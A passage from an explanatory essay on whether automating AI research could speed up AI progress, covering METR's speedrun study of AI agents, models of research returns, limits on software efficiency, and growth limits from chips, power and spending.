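The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and had a horizon of $2,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster and had the longest horizon. The newest models kept improving as they spent more, but each doubling of spending added only about the same small amount as the one before.

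The exact horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1% gain cost people $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be only $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. METR also ran each model only once.

METR does not think the agents were short of compute, even though experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. It blames that share on an inefficient set-up that gave the agents constant access to all the chips, and doubts that cheaper experiments would have raised their final speed-up much. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them different combinations of a few settings. The contest's maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but liked some of their ideas, such as a faster way of loading data.

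People found more improvements with far less hardware. One of the two contestants said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Both did most of their tests on a single chip, and each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on compute for all their records. At METR's wage, their time on just six of those records was worth about $21,000.

That may not be true of research on leading models. Each test in the speedrun uses eight chips for less than two minutes, while a test on a large model can use thousands of chips for days.

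### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation of why agents start quickly and then slow down. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them, slowly. An AI agent picks faster and more cheaply, but it can reach only the low ones. With different letters from theirs, the share of apples left on the tree is

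h · e^(−aX − bY) + (1 − h) · e^(−bY)

h is the share of apples within the agent's reach. X is the amount spent on the agent and Y is the amount spent on people, while a and b measure how quickly each finds apples still on the tree. Both can pick the low apples in the first term, but only people can pick the high apples in the second.

Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples and finds the ones within its reach ten times as fast per dollar as a person does. With a at 1 and b at 0.1 per thousand dollars, each would pick the following share when working alone:

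| Spending | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $4,000 | 29% | 33% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

The person overtakes the agent at about $3,400. Running the agent twice for $2,000 gives the same 29% as running it once for $4,000, because most of the low apples are gone by the second run. A company with a large budget should spend about the first $1,350 on the agent and the rest on people, because beyond that point an extra dollar finds more apples when spent on a person.

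The model fits METR's results fairly well, but METR based its measure partly on the model, so the study is not a fully independent test. The fit is weaker for the newest agents. In the table, doubling the agent's budget from $1,000 to $2,000 adds 7 percentage points and doubling it again adds only 3, but the newest agents gained roughly the same amount from each doubling. This suggests that their reach has no sharp cut-off.

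The ceiling in this model has a different cause from the ceiling that a low σ produces. More chips will speed up research that is short of compute. They won't help once agents have run out of improvements within their reach, but a more capable AI model will. Each new AI model can then bring a burst of progress before people have to take over again. Cunningham and Shetty say the process could sustain itself if each generation of agents improved the next by more than the previous generation had, which depends on how many fairly easy improvements remain. They leave compute shortages out of their model, so agents could face both limits at once.

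### Getting more from each experiment

Researchers might avoid a shortage of compute by testing ideas on small models. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-sized result, the compute for one full-sized test is enough for a thousand small ones. Whitfill and Wu include this in their experiment-based version, but a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change their condition for acceleration. To change it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from ever smaller tests.

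The evidence is mixed on whether small tests can find improvements that help large models. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, came out of the speedrun and cut its training time by 21%. According to Cunningham and Shetty, the developers of Kimi K2 later used it for a model with a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as the contest model. But Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and confirm. If so, Muon may not be typical of the improvements that matter most.

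The history of AI also counts against a very low σ. A reader of Davidson's post pointed out that the ratio of compute to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard limit. With σ at 0.5, even a thousandfold increase in compute could at most double the output of a fixed team. Davidson found the argument compelling and concluded that σ should be higher than the 0.83 in his example. He added that the argument is weaker if research depends on nearly full-sized experiments, because the number of those has grown much more slowly than raw compute.

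Better researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully. METR's contestants did this when they found more improvements on one chip than the agents found on 32. But METR did not vary the amount of compute, so its study can't show how far good judgement can replace experiments, or whether AI systems will develop better judgement than people.

Efficiency gains could also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Forethought argues that they have done this in the past and could keep doing it. If a doubling of efficiency halves the compute needed for every experiment and doubles the number of AI researchers that a cluster can run, both inputs to research double. Research effort then doubles whatever the value of σ, and acceleration again requires only that r exceed 1.

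This works only if the experiments stay the same except for the compute they need. In the speedrun they do, because the target is fixed. Training time has fallen from 45 minutes to under 2, so contestants can now run more than 20 tests in the time one used to take. METR found that the human effort needed for each 1% gain stayed about the same while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, even though contestants said good ideas were becoming rarer. Faster tests may be part of the reason, but METR did not separate their effect from that of experience and better tools.

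At a leading company the target does change. Suppose a company always spends 100 days training its best model on a cluster, and its researchers need tests that use a tenth as much compute. Each test takes 10 days on that cluster however good the software becomes, because the company uses efficiency gains to build a better model instead of finishing sooner. Whitfill and Wu make the same assumption in their experiment-based version, so efficiency gains don't increase the number of experiments. Nobody has shown which description fits research at leading companies better.

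### A trial with random compute budgets

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves its algorithms. Random assignment would isolate the effect of compute, which changed together with wages and model sizes in the company data. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. They admit that the most informative version would need enough compute for a leading company's training run, which few organisations have.

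Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both labour and compute at random. Human researchers are expensive, so a trial could use AI agents instead. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The equal-weights formula suggests that this survey would reveal little about σ. Doubling the number of researchers raises research effort 1.33-fold if σ is 0.5 and 1.46-fold if σ is 2, and no manager can guess that precisely. A large change would make the two values much easier to tell apart. Cutting a team's compute to a tenth would reduce its research effort by 82% if σ is 0.5 and by 57% if σ is 2. A useful trial would need some teams to work with far less compute than others for long enough to produce real improvements. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials, and in September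 2026 their group still listed one among the evidence it hoped AI companies would provide.

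## Estimating how far software can improve on fixed hardware

Software improvements on a fixed set of chips will eventually run out, however the research is done. How soon depends on the kind of improvement, because each kind has its own limit. We can calculate or prove some of these limits, but we can only guess the most important one for AI. The remaining room for improvement is easiest to compare in factors of ten. A thousandfold gain is three factors of ten, or about ten doublings.

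### Ceilings that can be calculated

Gains from faster code have the simplest limit, which is the chip's peak speed. A program that uses 40% of that speed can become at most 2.5 times as fast on the same chip, a gain of 0.4 orders of magnitude. Each gain leaves less room for later ones. Two successive 1.5-fold gains would take the program to 60% and then 90% of peak speed, leaving room for only an 11% speedup. A program at 5% of peak speed can become at most 20 times as fast, a gain of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

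Some algorithms have a proven minimum number of steps. Suppose a program sorts a list by comparing two items at a time. Three items can be in six orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so two comparisons can distinguish only four orders, and the program needs a third. In general, k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders, while n items have n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). Sorting 1,000 items therefore takes at least log₂(1,000!) comparisons in the worst case, which rounds up to 8,530.

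Bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are out of order, can need 499,500 comparisons to sort a list of 1,000 items. Merge sort, which dates from 1945, splits the list, sorts the halves and merges them, and never needs more than 8,977 comparisons. Switching to merge sort reduces the worst case by a factor of 56, but no method based on comparisons can reduce it by more than about another 5%.

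The proof doesn't cover methods that avoid comparisons. Counting sort, which tallies how often each value occurs, can sort 1,000 whole numbers from a similarly small range in about 4,000 steps. A limit on one kind of method is therefore not always a limit on the task, and limits on transformers or neural networks may likewise not apply to other methods.

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) surveyed 113 families of algorithms, each containing the known methods for solving one problem. They drew on 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. Almost half the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average.

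One example is the problem of finding the stretch of a list of numbers that has the largest sum. The first method, from 1977, took about n³ steps for n numbers. By 1982 researchers had reduced this to about n, which for a million numbers means about a trillion times fewer steps. The number of steps can't grow more slowly than n, because any method has to read all n numbers.

Progress also slowed across the whole survey. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the families already known, but the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson don't know why. Some algorithms may already have been optimal, and the remaining improvements to others may have been too hard to find. Since either is possible, a long period without improvement is only weak evidence that an algorithm can't be improved further.

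Engineers also cannot always use improvements that are possible in theory. Most of the computation in neural networks is matrix multiplication, and since 1990 theorists have known methods that need far fewer steps for enormous matrices. These methods have so much fixed overhead that nobody seems to have put them into practice.

The survey covers only problems with an exact answer, which excludes training a model to do research. Nobody has proved the minimum computation that such training requires.

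### How one stalled part limits the whole

Even unlimited progress on one part of a task may bring only a modest gain overall. Suppose training has two necessary parts whose costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts, each defined as the inverse of that part's cost, the overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

As A₁ grows without limit, 1/A₁ shrinks to zero and A approaches A₂. In the earlier example of a growth spurt, the two parts cost the same, so progress on one could give at most a twofold gain. The possible gain is larger when the stalled part is a smaller share of the total cost. In the next table, the first part starts at 90 units and its cost halves every year, while the second stays at 10.

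| Year | First part | Second part | Total cost | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 45 | 10 | 55 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 10 | 32.5 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 10 | 15.6 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 10 | 10.4 | 9.7 |
| No limit | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

By year 8, the part that keeps improving is 256 times as efficient, but the whole is less than 10 times as efficient. The maximum overall gain is 1 divided by the stalled part's share of the original compute. A 10% share limits the gain to a factor of 10, and a 1% share limits it to a factor of 100.

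The overall gain after t years is 10/(1 + 9 × 2^(−t)), a logistic S-curve with a ceiling of 10. The overall gain levels off even though the first part keeps improving exponentially, so someone who measured only that part would not see the slowdown.

In AI, the stalled part might be the simulated environments in which models practise tasks, if researchers couldn't reduce the compute needed to run them. That ceiling would be less permanent than the one on sorting, because it would last only until someone found a way to reduce it.

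### Comparing training with a human childhood

No proof sets a minimum amount of computation for learning, so researchers use the human brain as a yardstick. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume that a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and learns for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, which gives a total of 10²⁴ FLOP.

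If software learned as efficiently as a brain, the cluster of 1,000 chips, running at 20% of peak speed, could train the equivalent of an educated adult in about two months. It could then run 200 copies, each using as much computation per second as a brain.

Training Grok 4, one of the largest runs of 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times as much as the brain on these figures. But Grok 4 can't do everything an adult can, so this understates the gap between AI and the brain. Davidson and Houlden instead assume that the first AI able to do all AI research will take 10²⁸ FLOP to train, which makes the gap 10,000-fold.

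The result depends heavily on the brain's speed, for which published estimates commonly range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second.

| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Total over 30 years (FLOP) | Gap from Grok 4 | Gap from a model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 | 10,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 | 100 |

The 100,000-fold gap in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is towards the upper end of these figures. None of them includes any training that evolution did in advance. Including it would make the brain look less efficient and the gap smaller.

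### How far software could go beyond the brain

Software may be able to learn more efficiently than the brain. Davidson and Houlden estimate that, after matching the brain, it could improve by a further 4 to 10 factors of ten. Matching the brain takes four factors of ten, so the total is 8 to 14. Their simulations use a wider range of 6 to 16, with 11 in the middle. They count these gains from the moment when AI can do all AI research. Counting from the software of 2025 adds about three factors of ten.

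They got these figures by listing ways software might learn better than people do and estimating a gain for each. For example, better data might make learning 3 to 300 times as efficient, and a better basic learning method 3 to 30 times.

The item backed by the most calculation uses the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and training data. If each of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses (the connections between its cells) counts as one parameter, the brain is a huge model trained on very little data. Tamay Besiroglu calculated that a smaller model trained on more data could match the brain with 4.5 orders of magnitude (about 30,000 times) less compute.

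The published Chinchilla formula reproduces this figure. In it, a brain with 10¹⁴ parameters and 10²⁴ FLOP reaches the same loss as a model with about 400 million parameters trained on 14 billion tokens. But that model is about the size of a mid-sized GPT-2, which can't do what an adult can. The formula describes transformers trained on text, so the saving applies to brains only if their learning follows a curve of the same shape. The smaller model also needs about eight times as much data as the brain, so part of the saving depends on having more data.

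In the LessWrong comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a reader asked why the estimate for a better learning method stopped at 30 rather than 300 or 3 million. Tom Davidson agreed that this part was "especially ungrounded". He had asked people with relevant expertise to guess the gains and others to review the results. He thought another week of research and interviews could improve the estimate substantially.

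The paper's upper estimates were totaled as 12 factors of ten and then rounded down to 10, but another reader added them up and got 14. Davidson agreed and reran the simulation with 16. The height of the ceiling matters most for the extreme outcomes. In the rerun, the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year hardly changed from about 60%, but the chance of fitting in more than ten rose by around ten percentage points, from about 15%.

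The historical record is of little help in setting the upper end. Davidson had doubted the largest figures because researchers had found no well-supported efficiency gain much above 100-fold at a fixed level of ability. The same reader replied that this measures how much less compute is needed to match an old result, not how much results improve with the same compute. The first kind of gain probably has less room to grow, since nobody could train a human-level system with the few operations GPT-4 needs to process one token. Davidson accepted that this weakened his argument. The second kind of gain matters more for a fixed cluster, and he knew of no data on it.

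Another objection was that the model treats software as a single number, although training an AI system efficiently, running it efficiently and making it more capable are different things. As the example of added costs shows, some of these could stall while others could still improve by many factors of ten.

In the simulations, the ceiling slows progress long before software reaches it. Davidson and Houlden assume that the returns to research fall steadily as software improves, and that they have halved once software is halfway to the ceiling, measured in factors of ten. If returns start at their central estimate of 1.2 and the ceiling is 11 factors of ten away, returns drop below 1 after 1.8 factors of ten, or about a 70-fold gain, and progress would then stop accelerating. Davidson and Houlden say their assumption about falling returns could be badly wrong in either direction, and that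 returns could, for example, stay high until software was within one factor of ten of the ceiling.

### What a model can learn from its data

Models can also improve only as far as text is predictable. The scaling law introduced earlier includes a loss, E, that no model can remove, because some text, such as the next digit of a stranger's phone number, can't be predicted however much a model trains.

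In the Chinchilla formula, E, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, is 1.69. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a loss of about 1.94. With unlimited parameters and the same text, the loss would still be 1.85. Halving the part of the loss that comes from limited text would take about 12 times as much text, or training methods that get as much from each token as current methods get from about 12.

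E, like the 100% mark on a benchmark, limits a score rather than ability. It also applies to only one collection of text, and a model might learn more useful skills from another. How much further better data can take AI matters more, since better data may account for much of the progress so far. Epoch AI counts better data as part of software progress and says that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer.

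Millidge offered no detailed evidence for his claim in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, but he proposed a way to test it. Researchers could train old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change mattered more, and he expected it to be the data.

Patel and Han (2026) ran a similar test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model design and training method, and one public text dataset. They trained small models on combinations of these, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newer text reduced the compute needed for the same score 12-fold, and the newer designs and training methods reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it 15-fold over the six years, or about 1.57-fold a year, which is much less than the 44-fold reduction found by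 multiplying the two separate effects.

Most of the text collections were selected from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl. Patel and Han call this kind of progress "consumption of a finite stock". If only a tenth of an archive is useful for training, a perfect filter makes training ten times as efficient, and further filtering adds nothing. Even that gain may not be achievable for large models. They need so much text that strict filtering would mean training on the same pages dozens of times, which works less well than using more text of lower average quality.

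Small models probably benefit more from careful selection, so the 12-fold gain may not carry over to leading systems. The experiment also leaves out text written by AI or by paid experts. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and which has produced much of the progress of the past two years. It also captures little of the benefit of inventions that mainly make very large training runs possible, though these are less useful on a cluster that never grows.

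The gains from filtering are therefore one-off, but developers can also produce new data. A reader of Davidson and Houlden's paper argued that recent progress had used up an existing store of text, and that more AI researchers couldn't find another source as large as the internet. Davidson called the treatment of data one of the biggest weaknesses of his model. He added that web pages are a poor way to teach practical tasks, so many AI researchers might write much better training data.

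Cunningham and colleagues report that some researchers expect a lack of good data to hold AI back. Ho and colleagues have argued that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of existing data. Millidge expects the easy gains from data to slow, but he also sees signs that new designs and training methods are starting to contribute more. He takes the need for so many handmade examples as a sign that current systems still lack a central part of the ability to learn. If he is right, a better learning method would also ease the data limit, because models could learn more from the same examples.

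### The height of the S-curve

The table gives each ceiling as the number of factors of ten by which efficiency could still rise.

| Source of the ceiling | Factors of ten left | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Code that uses 40% of peak speed | 0.4 | Arithmetic |
| Code that uses 5% of peak speed | 1.3 | Arithmetic |
| Merge sort on 1,000 items | 0.02 | Proof |
| A stalled part that makes up 10% of the cost | 1 | Arithmetic, with an invented share |
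| Better data for learning, beyond the brain | 0.5 to 2.5 | Guess |
| Matching the brain, from a model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP | 2 to 6 | Rough estimates of the brain's speed |
| All software, once AI can do all AI research | 6 to 16 | Mostly guesses |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. If faster code were the only improvement left, the S-curve would flatten almost at once. If software can match the brain, it can probably improve by a few more factors of ten on a fixed cluster. If the guesses about limits beyond the brain are even roughly right, it can improve by many more.

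A high ceiling doesn't guarantee that software will get near it. The lowest ceiling in Davidson and Houlden's range is a millionfold gain, or six factors of ten. In the earlier example with returns to research of 0.7, a gain of that size took 136 years. With returns that low, growth would become very slow while most of the possible improvements were still undiscovered.

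## Estimating how long chips, power and money can keep growing

Companies add chips, buildings and power every month, unlike in the thought experiment, where the cluster stays at 1,000 chips. A shortage of hardware can therefore hold AI back only once that growth slows. Anyone who argues that resources will limit AI has to estimate when growth will slow and how much will remain afterwards.

The table combines figures from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated in November 2026), *AI data centers*, *Our latest work* and June 2026 analysis of the largest sites.

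| Quantity | Growth factor per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5 | 5 months |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 | 9 months |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3 | 7 months |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3 | 10 months |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 | 6 months |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 | 8 months |

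The two rates for the largest data centre differ by a factor of about 1.4 a year. This agrees with Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year.

Growth in chip sales has already slowed once. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions of computing power grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chip after ChatGPT's release, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Hints of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Growth at the largest sites has not slowed. Their doubling time is now seven months, down from the nine months that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reported for the leading AI supercomputers.

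### Electricity and local opposition

The data centre that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts (GW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI estimates that it has the computing power of 700,000 H100 chips and cost $35 billion.

If the power demand of the largest data centre kept doubling every ten months from 1.1 GW, it would pass 10 GW in under three years. In a little over seven years it would reach about 500 GW, as much electricity as the whole United States uses on average today. The trend therefore has to slow before about 2034, and probably well before.

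A limit on one site needn't limit the total, because companies can build in many places and spread a training run across them. But total demand for electricity is also rising fast. If the computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year and their energy efficiency grows 1.4-fold, the electricity they need grows about 1.8-fold a year.

Power stations and grid connections take years to plan and build, so construction speed may limit growth sooner than how much electricity a country could eventually produce. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, cite an argument by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho that compute growth will slow because lead times (the delays between deciding to build a cluster and using it) are increasing.

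Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who cite *The Economist*. Projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion, less than a tenth of what the industry now invests in a single year, so opposition has reduced growth only slightly so far. It could slow growth more as developers run out of places where they are welcome.

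### Chips and memory

Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI. Each chip needs fast memory, almost all of which comes from three manufacturers. New factories for chips or memory take years to build, so a shortage of one can hold back the other.

Leading AI companies have been able to increase their compute faster than chip production has grown because they started with a small share of the world's chips. Their spending grows three- to fourfold a year, and each dollar buys about 1.3 times as much compute as the year before. These rates imply that their compute grows about 3.9- to 5.2-fold a year, while chip sales grow 2.5-fold.

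If Anthropic and OpenAI together use a fifth of the world's AI compute, then at these rates they would use all of it in about two to four years. Other companies also want chips, so the two companies' growth would have to slow before then. Epoch AI likewise expects that the top companies may capture a much larger share of global compute within a few years, and that total chip production would then limit their growth more directly.

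Training compute has grown twice as fast as the supply of new compute, so the largest run's share of that supply doubles every year. The true share is uncertain, but if it were 1% now and this continued, the largest run would need the entire supply in under seven years.

### When spending would reach a tenth of world output

Epoch AI says that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. That is already about 0.8% of world output, which is about $120 trillion.

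The growth rates for chips give a rough growth rate for spending. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.3 times as much, spending must be growing about 1.9-fold a year. If world output grows 5% a year including inflation, the number of years until spending reaches a share s of output is

years = ln(s / 0.0083) / ln(g / 1.05)

where g is the yearly growth factor of spending and 0.0083 is the present share.

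| Yearly growth in spending | Years to 1% of world output | Years to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 0.3 | 4 |
| 1.5-fold | 0.5 | 7 |
| 1.25-fold | 1 | 14 |

At its current growth rate, AI investment would pass 1% of world output in early 2027 and 10% around the start of 2031. All investment, including housing, roads and factories, is only about a quarter of world output, so 10% for AI would require an enormous change in what economies produce.

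Individual companies can't keep increasing their spending at the current pace for long either. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026 at almost $10 billion, or about $40 billion a year. If that kept quadrupling every year, Anthropic alone would spend 1% of world output by early 2029 and 10% by the end of 2030.

A shortage of electricity would probably stop the trend before a shortage of money did. At the New Carlisle data centre's cost per gigawatt, $1 trillion pays for about 31 GW of new data centres. Spending a tenth of today's world economic output each year would pay for about 380 GW a year, or three quarters of average American electricity use.

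However, reaching a money limit would severely slow the growth of computing power, but not stop it. If AI's share of world output stopped rising, spending could still grow by 5% a year, and each dollar would still buy 1.3 times as much compute as the year before. The computing power of new chips would then grow about 1.4-fold a year, and would take more than seven years to rise tenfold, instead of two and a half at the current rate.

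### A forecast of AI progress with slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how such a slowdown would affect METR's time horizons. Their model consists of two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experimental compute. The function F converts effective compute into a time horizon, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The second equation is Jones's equation for research that gets harder, with experimental compute in place of researchers.

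If experimental compute grows steadily, efficiency ends up growing at λ/β (the returns to research) times that rate. If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, then

growth rate of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth rate of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, and Ho and Whitfill earlier estimated λ/β at about 0.95 for OpenAI. With these values, the horizon's growth rate is about 0.89 times that of compute.

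For example, if compute quadruples every year, horizons grow 3.4-fold a year and double about every seven months, which was METR's trend from 2019 to 2025. If compute only doubles every year, its growth rate is halved, and AI capability also grows half as fast, with horizons doubling about every fourteen months.

The model assumes that better algorithms come only from more compute, which is disputed. Under this assumption, neither human nor AI researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. If compute stopped growing, efficiency in the model would keep improving for a while, but each doubling would take longer than the last. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is contestable and that it rules out self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware. Their forecast shows what would follow from a compute bottleneck, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

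They relaxed the assumption a little by adding human researchers, whose number at OpenAI has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If compute growth halved while hiring continued at that rate, the growth rate of horizons would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small partly because the number of human researchers grows much more slowly than compute. The model leaves out AI researchers, whose number could grow far faster.

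Whitfill and colleagues tested the link between training compute and horizons by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose in roughly a straight line as compute grew about 10,000-fold. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, or 95% after they corrected for differences in how well each model balanced size and data. But they had to infer most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattened slightly for the largest models.

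The figures for future compute come from OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, as *The Information* reported them in September 2025. OpenAI wants to attract investors, so these projections could easily be too high. Even so, they imply that its compute growth will slow from about 2028.

| Task length and success rate | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One week, 50% | 2 years |
| One month, 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
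| One month, 80% | 7 years |

A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower pace. Suppose horizons double every seven months until 2028 and every fourteen months afterwards. The slowdown then delays a milestone two doublings away in 2028 by 14 months, and one six doublings away by 42 months.

Whitfill and colleagues also ran a version in which extra compute helps less and less, as the flattening for the largest models suggests. In that version, the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven.

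More recent data suggest that these dates are too late. Horizons have doubled roughly every four months since 2024, not every seven, and Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026. METR counts a month of work as about 167 hours, a little over three doublings away. At four months per doubling, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by about mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins.

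The faster trend also counts against the claim that horizons grow in proportion to compute. Horizon growth sped up by about three quarters when the doubling time fell from seven months to four, but growth in chip sales slowed after 2023. Compute growth inside the leading companies may have slowed less, and new training methods may have made each unit of compute more useful. In either case, the ratio that Whitfill and colleagues estimated from past data did not stay constant.

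METR's researchers gave a milder forecast in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They expected limits on compute to slow the growth of horizons somewhat, and more investment in algorithms to make up part of the difference. They also expected AI systems to automate much of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would speed up progress.

### Revenue that pays for more chips

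AI itself can also raise the hardware ceiling. More capable systems earn more revenue, which companies spend on more chips to build still more capable systems. AI could also help design better chips and build factories faster.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these loops in one model. Research in one sector, such as software, raises the productivity of research in others, such as chip design, and higher economic output pays for more research in all of them. Growth accelerates if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if each loop alone would fade out.

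In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI automates all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. As with Cohen's population equations, an infinite result means the model leaves out whatever limit would eventually stop the growth. Davidson and colleagues say bottlenecks don't overturn their conclusion if task automation advances fast enough, which is a demanding condition.

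Cunningham and colleagues give a formula that adds up the strengths of the separate loops, and progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1. They leave its calibration for future work, but recent figures allow a rough illustration. The research loop sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by about 15%, and the same threshold applies to the loop in which revenue pays for training compute. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year while the index has risen by 14 points a year. That is about 8% more revenue per point, or about half the threshold.

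| Loop | Approximate strength |
|---|---|
| Better AI makes research more productive | 0.56 |
| Revenue pays for more training compute | 0.51 |
| Revenue pays for more research compute | 0.34 |
| Total | 1.41 |

The 0.34 depends on the assumptions that compute is two thirds of research spending and that the returns to research are 1. The total leaves out the effect of revenue on data.

This calculation doesn't establish that AI progress is already accelerating on its own, because it credits all revenue growth to better models. Some of that growth came from customers who were slow to adopt older models. If better models caused only half of the growth, the total would fall to about 0.99. If METR's survey is also a better guide to productivity than Anthropic's, the total would be between 0.57 and 0.71. The calculation does show that several loops could be strong enough in combination even if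 each is too weak by itself.

The revenue loop is also slower than the software loop, because building factories and power lines takes longer than copying programs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that investors who expect future profits still finance most of the leading companies' spending, rather than revenue. If investors lost confidence, spending could fall even while AI systems kept improving.

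There is less evidence of a loop through the whole economy, in which AI raises output and the extra output funds more AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8% over the next three. If AI does not make world output grow faster, the money limit stays where it is.

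Forethought's researchers are more optimistic about hardware than about software. They put the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50%, compared with about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for greater chip production. These judgements assume that AI has already automated the relevant work, including building factories, so they don't mean that hardware growth will speed up soon.

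### Whether efficiency reduces the demand for chips

If a better algorithm halves the compute needed for a task, companies could buy fewer chips. They could also lower their prices, and customers might then use so much more AI that total demand for compute rises. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this effect in 1865, when more efficient steam engines were increasing Britain's use of coal.

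How efficiency gains affect total compute use depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly usage responds to price. If efficiency triples and prices fall to a third, usage rises by a factor of 3^e. Each use needs a third as much compute, so total compute changes by a factor of 3^(e−1).

| Elasticity | Change in usage | Change in total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 0.6 times |
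| 1 | 3 times | No change |
| 1.5 | 5.2 times | 1.7 times |

So far, efficiency and spending have risen together. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Over the same period, Anthropic's yearly spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $40 billion.

That clearly counts against the idea that efficiency gains have shrunk the industry's demand for chips. It doesn't show that elasticity is above 1, because models also became much more capable, and customers will pay for new abilities even if prices don't fall. A proper test would measure how much more customers used a model of unchanged quality after its price fell.

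If efficiency gains bring in more customers and revenue, they help companies buy more chips while chips are for sale. When a hardware limit keeps a cluster at a fixed size, the extra customers compete with researchers for its chips.

### The least energy a computation can use

Physics sets an outer limit on how much computing a given amount of electricity can do. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information, a single 0 or 1, releases at least this much heat:

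E = kT ln 2

T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

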